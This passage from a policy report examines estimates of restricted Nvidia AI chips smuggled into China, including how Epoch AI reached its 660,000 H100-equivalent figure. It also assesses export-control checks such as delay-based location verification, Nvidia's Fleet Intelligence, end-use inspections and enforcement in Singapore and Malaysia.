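Another borrower at the same data center, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a server with GB200 chips, which are also Blackwells, and 32 servers with H200s. It took out its loan in late 2025, before the United States began allowing H200 exports to China. The US government still refuses to license Blackwells for China. So this hardware almost certainly reached China through diversion, though nobody has identified who moved it.

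The loan may also suggest what such hardware is worth in China. Megaspeed's GB300 imports in November 2025 were worth about $45,000 a chip. At that price, 72 chips would cost about $3.2 million, less than a quarter of the loan. Either the lender had other security or the rack was worth several times as much in Shanghai as in Malaysia.

The New York Times found that a larger quantity, nearly 400 servers with restricted chips, had ended up at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui linked to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed chief executive, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). At eight chips per server, that is about 3,200 chips. Reuters found that companies connected to her family and associates had used $301 million of servers and networking equipment in financing deals in China, according to Open Magazine's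 *Alice Huang-linked firms tied to $301 million China AI hardware trail* (2026). The export history of that equipment is unknown. The New York Times, Reuters and Bloomberg may have found some of the same machines, so adding their totals could count machines more than once.

Lava, an Israeli security firm, instead looked for chips over the internet. Tom's Hardware reported that the firm identified 32 B300s, another Blackwell model, in the network of state-owned China Telecom but could not tell where they physically were.

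An H200 found in China is weaker evidence of unlicensed export than it was in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent have since received licensed H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

### The $7.5 billion figure

In November 2026 several outlets reported that $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China through Alice Huang's companies. The figure seems to have originated in The Information's *How Jensen Huang's Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia*. On November 10, Morales (2026) credited The Information in *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* and wrote that Alice Huang had helped move 240,000 banned chips "into China". A day later, EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) repeated the figure from the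 South Korean broadcaster YTN. YTN had cited Reuters, which had drawn on The Information.

EconoTimes, though the furthest removed from the original reporting, noted that Chinese companies received the 240,000 chips either directly or by renting computing power. The YTN account did not establish how many had physically reached China. The $7.5 billion therefore includes both smuggling and rentals, which were generally legal until November 2026. It also covers companies in the network other than Megaspeed, including a Shanghai company that had become a preferred Nvidia cloud partner in October 2023.

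On December 1 Reuters reported an even larger number, based on 110 internal contract approvals in which Megaspeed recorded about $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware. The Next Web's *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (2026) explains that the total includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, and that the documents do not show any hardware reaching China. Two entries record $3.64 billion in refundable deposits from Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. In this type of deal the customer uses chips in data centers abroad, so a good part of the $13.3 billion is probably related to rentals.

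### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated the smuggling total in two ways. One starts from the chips that smugglers are known or alleged to have diverted, and the other from the Chinese market where dealers resell them. To add up different chip models, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents based on how many 8-bit operations each can do per second. An A100 counts as about 0.3 H100s and a B200 as about 2.5. The estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

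The diversion estimate begins with 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for 111,000, so two cases supply almost nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI then makes three adjustments:

1. It allows for chips that may not have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers did, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips.
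2. It discounts the allegations by about 20% because some may be false or exaggerated.
3. It scales the result up for undetected smuggling, on the assumption that journalists and investigators have found about a quarter of the total.

Since all these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from a plausible range for each input. The median result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and 90% of the results lie between 180,000 and 1.6 million.

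A rough calculation with the middle values gives a similar answer. Three-quarters of the Super Micro total, half of the Megaspeed total and all the rest add up to about 190,000. Subtracting 20% leaves about 153,000, and multiplying by four gives about 610,000.

Epoch AI estimates resales by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and mostly 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer per year. These ranges come from an earlier study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. With values near the middle of the ranges, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch AI adds about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

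The resale estimate also allows for much larger dealers between April and July 2025, after the United States restricted the H20. The Financial Times reviewed contracts from those months for more than $1 billion of smuggled chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). The median resale estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

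Epoch AI averages the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents (about 466,000 physical chips), with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Smuggling grew from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the chips were newer and faster.

Epoch AI estimates that the chips in the alleged cases had about a quarter of the computing power of the chips China had made itself or imported legally, so those other supplies must have been around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up about 35% of China's total computing power at the median estimate, 20% at the low end of the range and 57% at the high end.

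### The assumptions that matter most

The detection rate affects the result more than any other input. With the other inputs in the rough calculation at their middle values, a rate of 10% gives about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and a rate of 80% gives about 190,000. Epoch AI gives the range as 10–80% in its main text but 10–60% in a note. Detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) influenced its central figure of 25%. These are loose comparisons, since hiding income on a tax return has little in common with moving heavy hardware across a border.

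Applying one detection rate to every scheme probably makes the estimate too high. At 25%, undetected schemes would account for three times the volume of all the known ones, including Super Micro and Megaspeed. But a company that buys billions of dollars of servers is more likely to attract attention than a dealer who sells a few dozen chips a month, so investigators have probably found more than a quarter of the large-scale trade. Some large cases may still be secret, though, since BIS stopped shipments to the front company in the Super Micro case long before the case became public.

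Megaspeed's missing chips are the next most important. In the rough calculation, the total is about 430,000 if none reached China and 790,000 if all did. Oreskovic reports that the December 8 indictment adds to earlier allegations about Super Micro computers. Epoch AI had treated the two as separate schemes, so if they overlap, it has counted some chips twice.

The lower end of the combined range, 290,000, is less reliable than it looks. It is higher than the lower end of either separate estimate because averaging two random results makes extreme values rarer. That is reasonable if the two methods' errors are independent, but the methods share five cases.

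Other estimates are close to Epoch AI's, but they aren't independent of it. The CNAS study estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from that figure and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI modeled its resale estimate on the same study. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates would be affected.

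There is strong evidence for a trade of tens of thousands of chips, even without allowing for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that the Financial Times contracts cover about 24,000 chips. Prosecutors say that $510 million worth of Super Micro servers reached China in two months. Those servers would contain about 16,000 chips, some of which may also be in Epoch AI's count. The total is probably in the hundreds of thousands, because that would require only two or three undetected chips for each one in these records and the other cases. But the claim that smuggled chips supply a third of China's computing power depends on the detection rate, so people who cite it should also give the range.

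### Why C4ADS's total is so much smaller

At $30,000 a chip, roughly what the Chinese universities paid, Epoch AI's 466,000 chips would be worth about $14 billion. C4ADS traced $15.1 million, or about 500 chips, which is roughly one chip in 900. The dollar figures in circulation differ this much mainly because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Does it show chips in China? |
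|---|---|---|
| $15.1 million (C4ADS) | University purchases and 50 shipments | Yes, or on their way there |
| $301 million (Reuters, in Open Magazine) | Servers and network gear in financing deals | Yes, but not how the hardware got there |
| Over $1 billion (Financial Times, in Export Compliance Daily) | Sales contracts from about three months of 2025 | Yes, if the sellers delivered |
| $4.6 billion (Bloomberg, in Epoch AI) | Megaspeed's imports into Southeast Asia | No |
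| $7.5 billion (The Information) | Chips that Alice Huang's network supplied or rented out | Some, but the share is unknown |
| $13.3 billion (Reuters, in The Next Web) | Megaspeed's contracts, with overlaps | No |

C4ADS's methods would miss nearly all of a large smuggling trade. Commercial AI developers need far more chips than a university department does, and they don't publish tenders. Misdeclared shipments, rented chips and processors inside "domestic" servers would also go uncounted. C4ADS would therefore have found few chips whether the hidden trade was worth $1 billion or $30 billion, so its total is not evidence for or against Epoch AI's estimate.

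### What would narrow the range

Serial numbers would help most, because investigators could use them to measure the detection rate instead of guessing it. Gigabyte presumably knows who first bought the rack in Shanghai, and other server makers keep similar records. Investigators could collect serial numbers from Chinese loan filings, ask the manufacturers who first bought the machines, and work out what share came from known schemes. A share of about 25% would support Epoch AI's central estimate, while 70% would imply a much smaller total. The sample would have to include ordinary borrowers, since reporters have so far concentrated on companies linked to Alice Huang.

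The inventory that Megaspeed's lawyers are preparing could establish what happened to up to 111,000 H100-equivalents. A trial in the Super Micro case might show how many of the servers reached China beyond the $510 million worth that prosecutors have specified.

Estimates for 2026 will also need figures for licensed H200 deliveries. Without them, researchers can't tell how many of the H200s now in China arrived illegally. BIS could publish a total without naming the buyers.

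## Whether the proposed checks would stop diversion

C4ADS recommended three remedies: checking after a sale that the authorized user still has the chips, working more closely with governments in Southeast Asia, and getting companies to treat compliance as a continuing duty. Congress and Nvidia have put more effort into a fourth, software that estimates where a chip is running. Together, the four measures would make it much harder to divert thousands of chips from a known data center, as may have happened at Megaspeed. They would do less to stop dealers who sell one server at a time, and almost nothing about the several hundred thousand restricted chips probably already in China.

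### Locating a chip by signal delay

Delay-based location verification uses a signal's travel time to work out how far away a chip can be. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers per second. Because the signal travels both ways, the chip can't be farther away than a signal could go in half the measured time.

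Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 20 milliseconds. The signal took at most 10 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 2,000 kilometers. It can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. It could be in Singapore, Malaysia, Jakarta or Bangkok. Ruling out all of China would take a slightly stricter limit, because the southern tip of the Chinese island of Hainan is just under 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. A chip in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, should pass easily.

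A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is. Cables don't run in straight lines and busy networks add delays, so a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer could be in Hong Kong or in Johor. A regulator would have to repeat the test, use another landmark or ask the owner. So although the method is good for confirming that a chip is where it should be, it is a poor way to prove that somebody has moved it.

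Several landmarks can narrow a chip's location to within tens to hundreds of kilometers, according to the policy paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). That is usually enough to identify the country, but it might not be in northern Vietnam, since Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border.

The server also has to verify which chip answered. Nvidia's newer chips hold a secret key that lets them prove their identity, a process called attestation. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) quotes James Petrie, a specialist at the Future of Life Institute, who says the key is on the chip and difficult to remove. GPS would be less suitable because its signals often can't get through the walls of a data center.

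The cost would be small. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that updating the chips' built-in software would cost less than $1 million and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is less than 0.3% of the value of the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported. Developers have already demonstrated a simple version of the check on the H100.

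### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can show

Nvidia offers something similar in Fleet Intelligence, a free service it designed mainly for maintenance. The customer installs a small program on each server to send data to Nvidia's cloud. In a blog post from May, Nvidia described the program as read-only, meaning it can't change anything on the server, and published its source code so that customers can inspect it.

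Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the program collects, including each GPU's serial number and the server's public internet address, software versions and last start time. The list also includes temperatures, power use, memory errors and how busy the chips are. The machine details listed don't include a location, and an internet address is only a rough guide to one.

A more direct method estimates a chip's country partly from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. According to TechInformed, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that does this. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says Fleet Intelligence now uses such delays. It is unclear how accurate the estimates are. Customers also assign their own machines to "compute zones", and Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* shows new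 machines as "Unassigned" until they do. A zone's label is therefore the customer's statement about where a machine is.

Fleet Intelligence can also check daily that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its built-in software. The check works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The service reports serial numbers and health for the H100 and H200 but doesn't offer the check for them, and it doesn't support the A100. These older models make up much of what C4ADS, Reuters and WireScreen found Chinese institutions buying.

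When Nvidia presented the software in December 2025, it was optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that this might limit its value against smugglers, who would have no reason to install it. Nvidia has since made it compulsory for some customers. On November 6, 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register to become official Nvidia partners. The requirement Nvidia announced on November 30 covers all specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States.

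Megaspeed was such a company, so Nvidia has chosen a sensible group to start with. But the requirement doesn't mention universities, resellers or server makers such as Aivres. It is also unclear when the requirement takes effect and whether it covers chips customers already have. Nvidia says the service covers about 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported.

Fleet Intelligence can show that an enrolled chip is running and probably which country it is in. It doesn't show who is renting the chip, so BIS can't use it to find out whether a data center in Johor is serving a company in Shenzhen. BIS will presumably see the results only when it asks for them, because the tool is meant for BIS audits. Nvidia can't use the tool to switch off a chip that turns up in China.

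### Security, privacy and customer trust

Nvidia's best-known objection is about security. In August 2025 it rejected proposals to build remote "kill switches" into exported chips, writing that there is "no such thing as a ‘good’ secret backdoor", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Hackers could also use a hidden way into a chip. Nvidia compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in access for US government agencies, which the government promoted in 1993. Researchers found a serious flaw in it within about a year, as CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* recounts.

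This is a good argument against kill switches, but timing a reply requires neither a kill switch nor a secret backdoor. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* makes the same point about the Chip Security Act. Any program that connects to an outside server adds some risk, but Nvidia evidently considers the risk acceptable, since it built such a program and now requires some customers to run it.

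The privacy objection applies more to Fleet Intelligence than to a simple delay test. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that the proposed test would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip". Fleet Intelligence records how busy each chip is, how full its memory is and how much power it draws. Those figures could show Nvidia when a cloud company's business is growing or shrinking, though they don't expose anyone's data. A regulator that only wants to stop smuggling could ask for much less information.

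Nvidia and other chip companies also fear losing customers who distrust tracked hardware. China's internet regulator gave them some reason to worry in 2025, when it demanded that Nvidia explain an alleged backdoor for tracking and disabling the H20. Transformer reports that two trade groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, urged Congress that July to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" requirements and first study whether they were feasible.

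Supporters reply that verification could increase exports. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that without the bill, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions that send buyers to Chinese suppliers and looser ones that let smugglers take the chips. That overstates the problem, since BIS can also inspect buyers or license them one at a time. But the new license requirement for Malaysia and Singapore has made the argument more realistic, because a customer there may prefer a tracked chip to being refused a license. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, worries that the new rules will slow business with honest customers and end up "vilifying an entire region". Yet if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helps his company get approved, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it" (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia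 To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Customers in China are a harder case. They can legally buy some H200s, but their government has told them to be suspicious of American chips, so a tracking requirement might persuade them to buy from Huawei instead. However, BIS has more reason to want checks in China than anywhere else, because it has trouble inspecting buyers there.

### Chips that don't answer

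A delay test works only when a chip is running and connected to a network. It can't find a chip on a ship or in a warehouse, and a military laboratory might keep its machines off the internet. Avellar and Grunewald accept this limit and propose using the test as a first screen, followed by a video inspection or a visit when something looks wrong.

A chip's failure to report can still be useful evidence if someone knows which chips should be reporting. A seller could require every chip to report within a few weeks of delivery and regularly after that. Some would fail to do so for ordinary reasons, such as breakdowns. At an American supercomputing center with 1,056 A100s and H100s, staff replaced about 0.45% of the GPUs a year, according to a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite. At that rate, Megaspeed would have replaced about 600 of its 136,000 chips in a year. If 50,000 had failed to report,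 breakdowns could not have explained it. The chips might have been new ones waiting to be installed, which inspectors could have checked by opening the boxes.

A new requirement would mainly affect future sales and do little about chips already smuggled. Nvidia could offer the software update for H100s it sold years ago, but the owners would have to install it, and a Chinese company with smuggled chips has no reason to. Those chips will matter less each year as faster ones come out, but they may be useful for a long time to a laboratory that needs only a few dozen.

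### How an end-use check works

An end-use check is slower and more expensive than a signal test, but inspectors can look at chips that aren't running. Avellar and Grunewald describe how one should proceed:

1. Before the visit, the company hands over its export license, its statement of how it will use the chips, an inventory with serial numbers, a plan of the racks and its delivery records.
2. At the site, inspectors pick chips at random and compare their serial numbers with the inventory and with what the exporter told BIS.
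3. They take photographs with the time and place recorded.
4. They write a report listing any discrepancies and recommending what to do next, such as a second visit or an enforcement case.

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm the identity of the people showing them around and check that the machines work.

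Inspectors can detect diversion with a small random sample if many chips are missing. If 37% of a company's chips are gone, as Bloomberg's figures for Megaspeed might imply, inspectors who pick ten chips at random from the import records and ask to see them have about a 99% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If only 1% are gone, they would need to pick about 300 to have a 95% chance. Inspections are therefore much better at catching large-scale diversion than at catching an employee who sells a few servers.

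The calculation works only if inspectors choose from a reliable list of what the company received. BIS often doesn't have one, because export filings and license applications show how much a company has received over time but not what it currently holds, and the general recordkeeping rules don't require exporters to keep inventory logs. BIS does require data centers in one special approval program to keep these logs and report twice a year. It could extend that requirement to everyone who gets a license under the November rule, which would give inspectors in Malaysia and Singapore a much better list.

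Even a good inspection covers only the places inspectors visit. In October 2025 an Nvidia spokesman told the New York Times that employees had visited Megaspeed that week and "found no evidence of diversion", according to a copy of the article on World Trade Scanner. Nvidia's general counsel later testified that he blocked sales to Megaspeed that month because it had refused access to sites in Malaysia. Both statements may be true if they concern different buildings. Similarly, Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency's focus on particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

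Another suggested check would spare inspectors a site visit. BIS would pick a few serial numbers at random, and the owner would have to send those chips to an American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. A chip in Shanghai would be hard to get to Kuala Lumpur in that time. BIS would first need a register of who owns which chips, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. Removing a chip from a tightly packed Blackwell rack might also be harder than swapping one of the older models in the supercomputing study.

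Avellar and Grunewald rate inspections, return requests and delay tests as highly effective, and rate document and video checks lower. The ratings are their own judgments, and neither return requests nor delay tests have yet been part of export enforcement. Grunewald works for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that has promoted location verification for years.

### Whether BIS could do the checking

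The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think that even this would not fully close the gap in the bureau's resources, which they blame largely on a small budget and outdated technology. The money would also have to pay for writing rules and processing licenses. The 290 extra enforcement agents that Commerce Secretary Lutnick requested in April would have to cover the many other goods BIS controls as well as chips.

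It is unclear how many BIS officers work in Southeast Asia or how many end-use checks they make there each year. BIS could easily publish both numbers, and Congress would need them to judge whether the extra agents are enough. But more checks would achieve little if BIS acted on the findings as slowly as it did with Megaspeed.

Location software would help BIS choose which sites to visit, but somebody would still have to investigate the alerts. Avellar and Grunewald want independent auditors to do much of this work. BIS would accredit them, though it currently has no system for doing so. Using auditors would allow more inspections without a large increase in government staff, but an auditor that depends on a data center for its fees may be reluctant to find problems there. BIS could reduce that problem by assigning the auditors itself.

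### What Singapore and Malaysia have done

US officials depend on the local government for access to a data center in another country, and for the customs records that show where a server went next. Avellar and Grunewald warn that tracing chips after a foreign company has bought them may be impractical without a formal agreement between the governments.

Singapore's investigations and prosecutions have had limited results so far. By March 2025, Singapore had charged three men with fraud in cases that local media linked to Nvidia chips for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Singapore's government said that servers shipped from the United States to Singapore had gone on to Malaysia, and that it didn't know their final destination. No verdict is known in these cases. Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed's former chief executive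 ended without charges.

Singapore doesn't enforce US export bans, so its prosecutors have to bring a fraud case and prove that somebody lied to a supplier. US investigators could help a great deal, because they can get the sales records that show what a buyer promised, but Singapore says it has received little American help.

Malaysia started with weaker rules and has tightened them. On June 18, 2025, its trade ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, though it offered to help other governments monitor sensitive trade. The next month, the ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country.

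A US license lets BIS review the sale to a Malaysian buyer. The Malaysian permit lets local officials review the onward shipment, which is the part of the route that US officials see least. Both reviews depend on honest paperwork unless customs officers open the crates. It is unclear how many permits Malaysia has granted or refused, or whether it has prosecuted anyone for shipping chips without one.

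Malaysia's government has less reason to restrict rentals, because data centers bring in investment and some of their customers are Chinese companies. In the June 2025 statement, the ministry said that data centers "are free to make their own commercial decisions". Washington can therefore expect more help with servers that leave Malaysia illegally than with Chinese customers who use servers in Malaysia.

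Taiwan has also begun prosecuting people over chip exports, but stricter controls in a few places could move the trade to others, such as Vietnam or India.

### Which checks suit which route

None of these checks would work very well against Chinese universities, which often buy a few chips through a reseller. An inspector would need Chinese permission to visit, and Singapore or Malaysia can't do anything about a resale inside China. Location checks could help indirectly with new chips. If a chip registered to a company in Thailand stopped responding and its serial number later appeared in a Chinese document, investigators would know whose sales to examine. Licensed H200s, however, are supposed to be in China. A delay test could confirm the country, but it probably couldn't distinguish a licensed buyer from a blacklisted university in the same city. BIS would need to make the licensed buyers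 account for each chip, perhaps as a condition of their next license.

Cooperation with transit countries is more promising against shipments through Southeast Asia and India. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) describes a typical case. Trade records show that a Vietnamese company linked to a Chinese one sent eight A100s to a Hong Kong firm in July 2024 and 16 in October. The records named the chips, so a customs officer who could see the records and hold the goods could have stopped both shipments. Fleet Intelligence would not have helped, because it doesn't support the A100. Visiting every buyer of one or two servers would cost too much, but exporters could require automatic location reporting for newer chips.

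All the remedies would help with a company like Megaspeed. It had tens of thousands of chips, so inspectors could have found a large shortage by asking to see a few of them. A delay test could have shown which imported chips were running in Malaysia or Indonesia, and the governments there could have helped inspectors look for the rest. Each check would have been more useful in 2024, before anyone had time to move the hardware.

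But knowing where Megaspeed's chips are doesn't settle who owns the company, and C4ADS found that its owners may have ties to China. Avellar and Grunewald would have exporters search corporate filings for hidden owners before a sale, much as C4ADS did afterwards. They also propose audits of how much computing power a cloud company provides to each customer. BIS will need something like that to enforce its new limit on rentals, because the chips a Chinese company rents legally can be in the same rack in Johor as those it rents without the required license.
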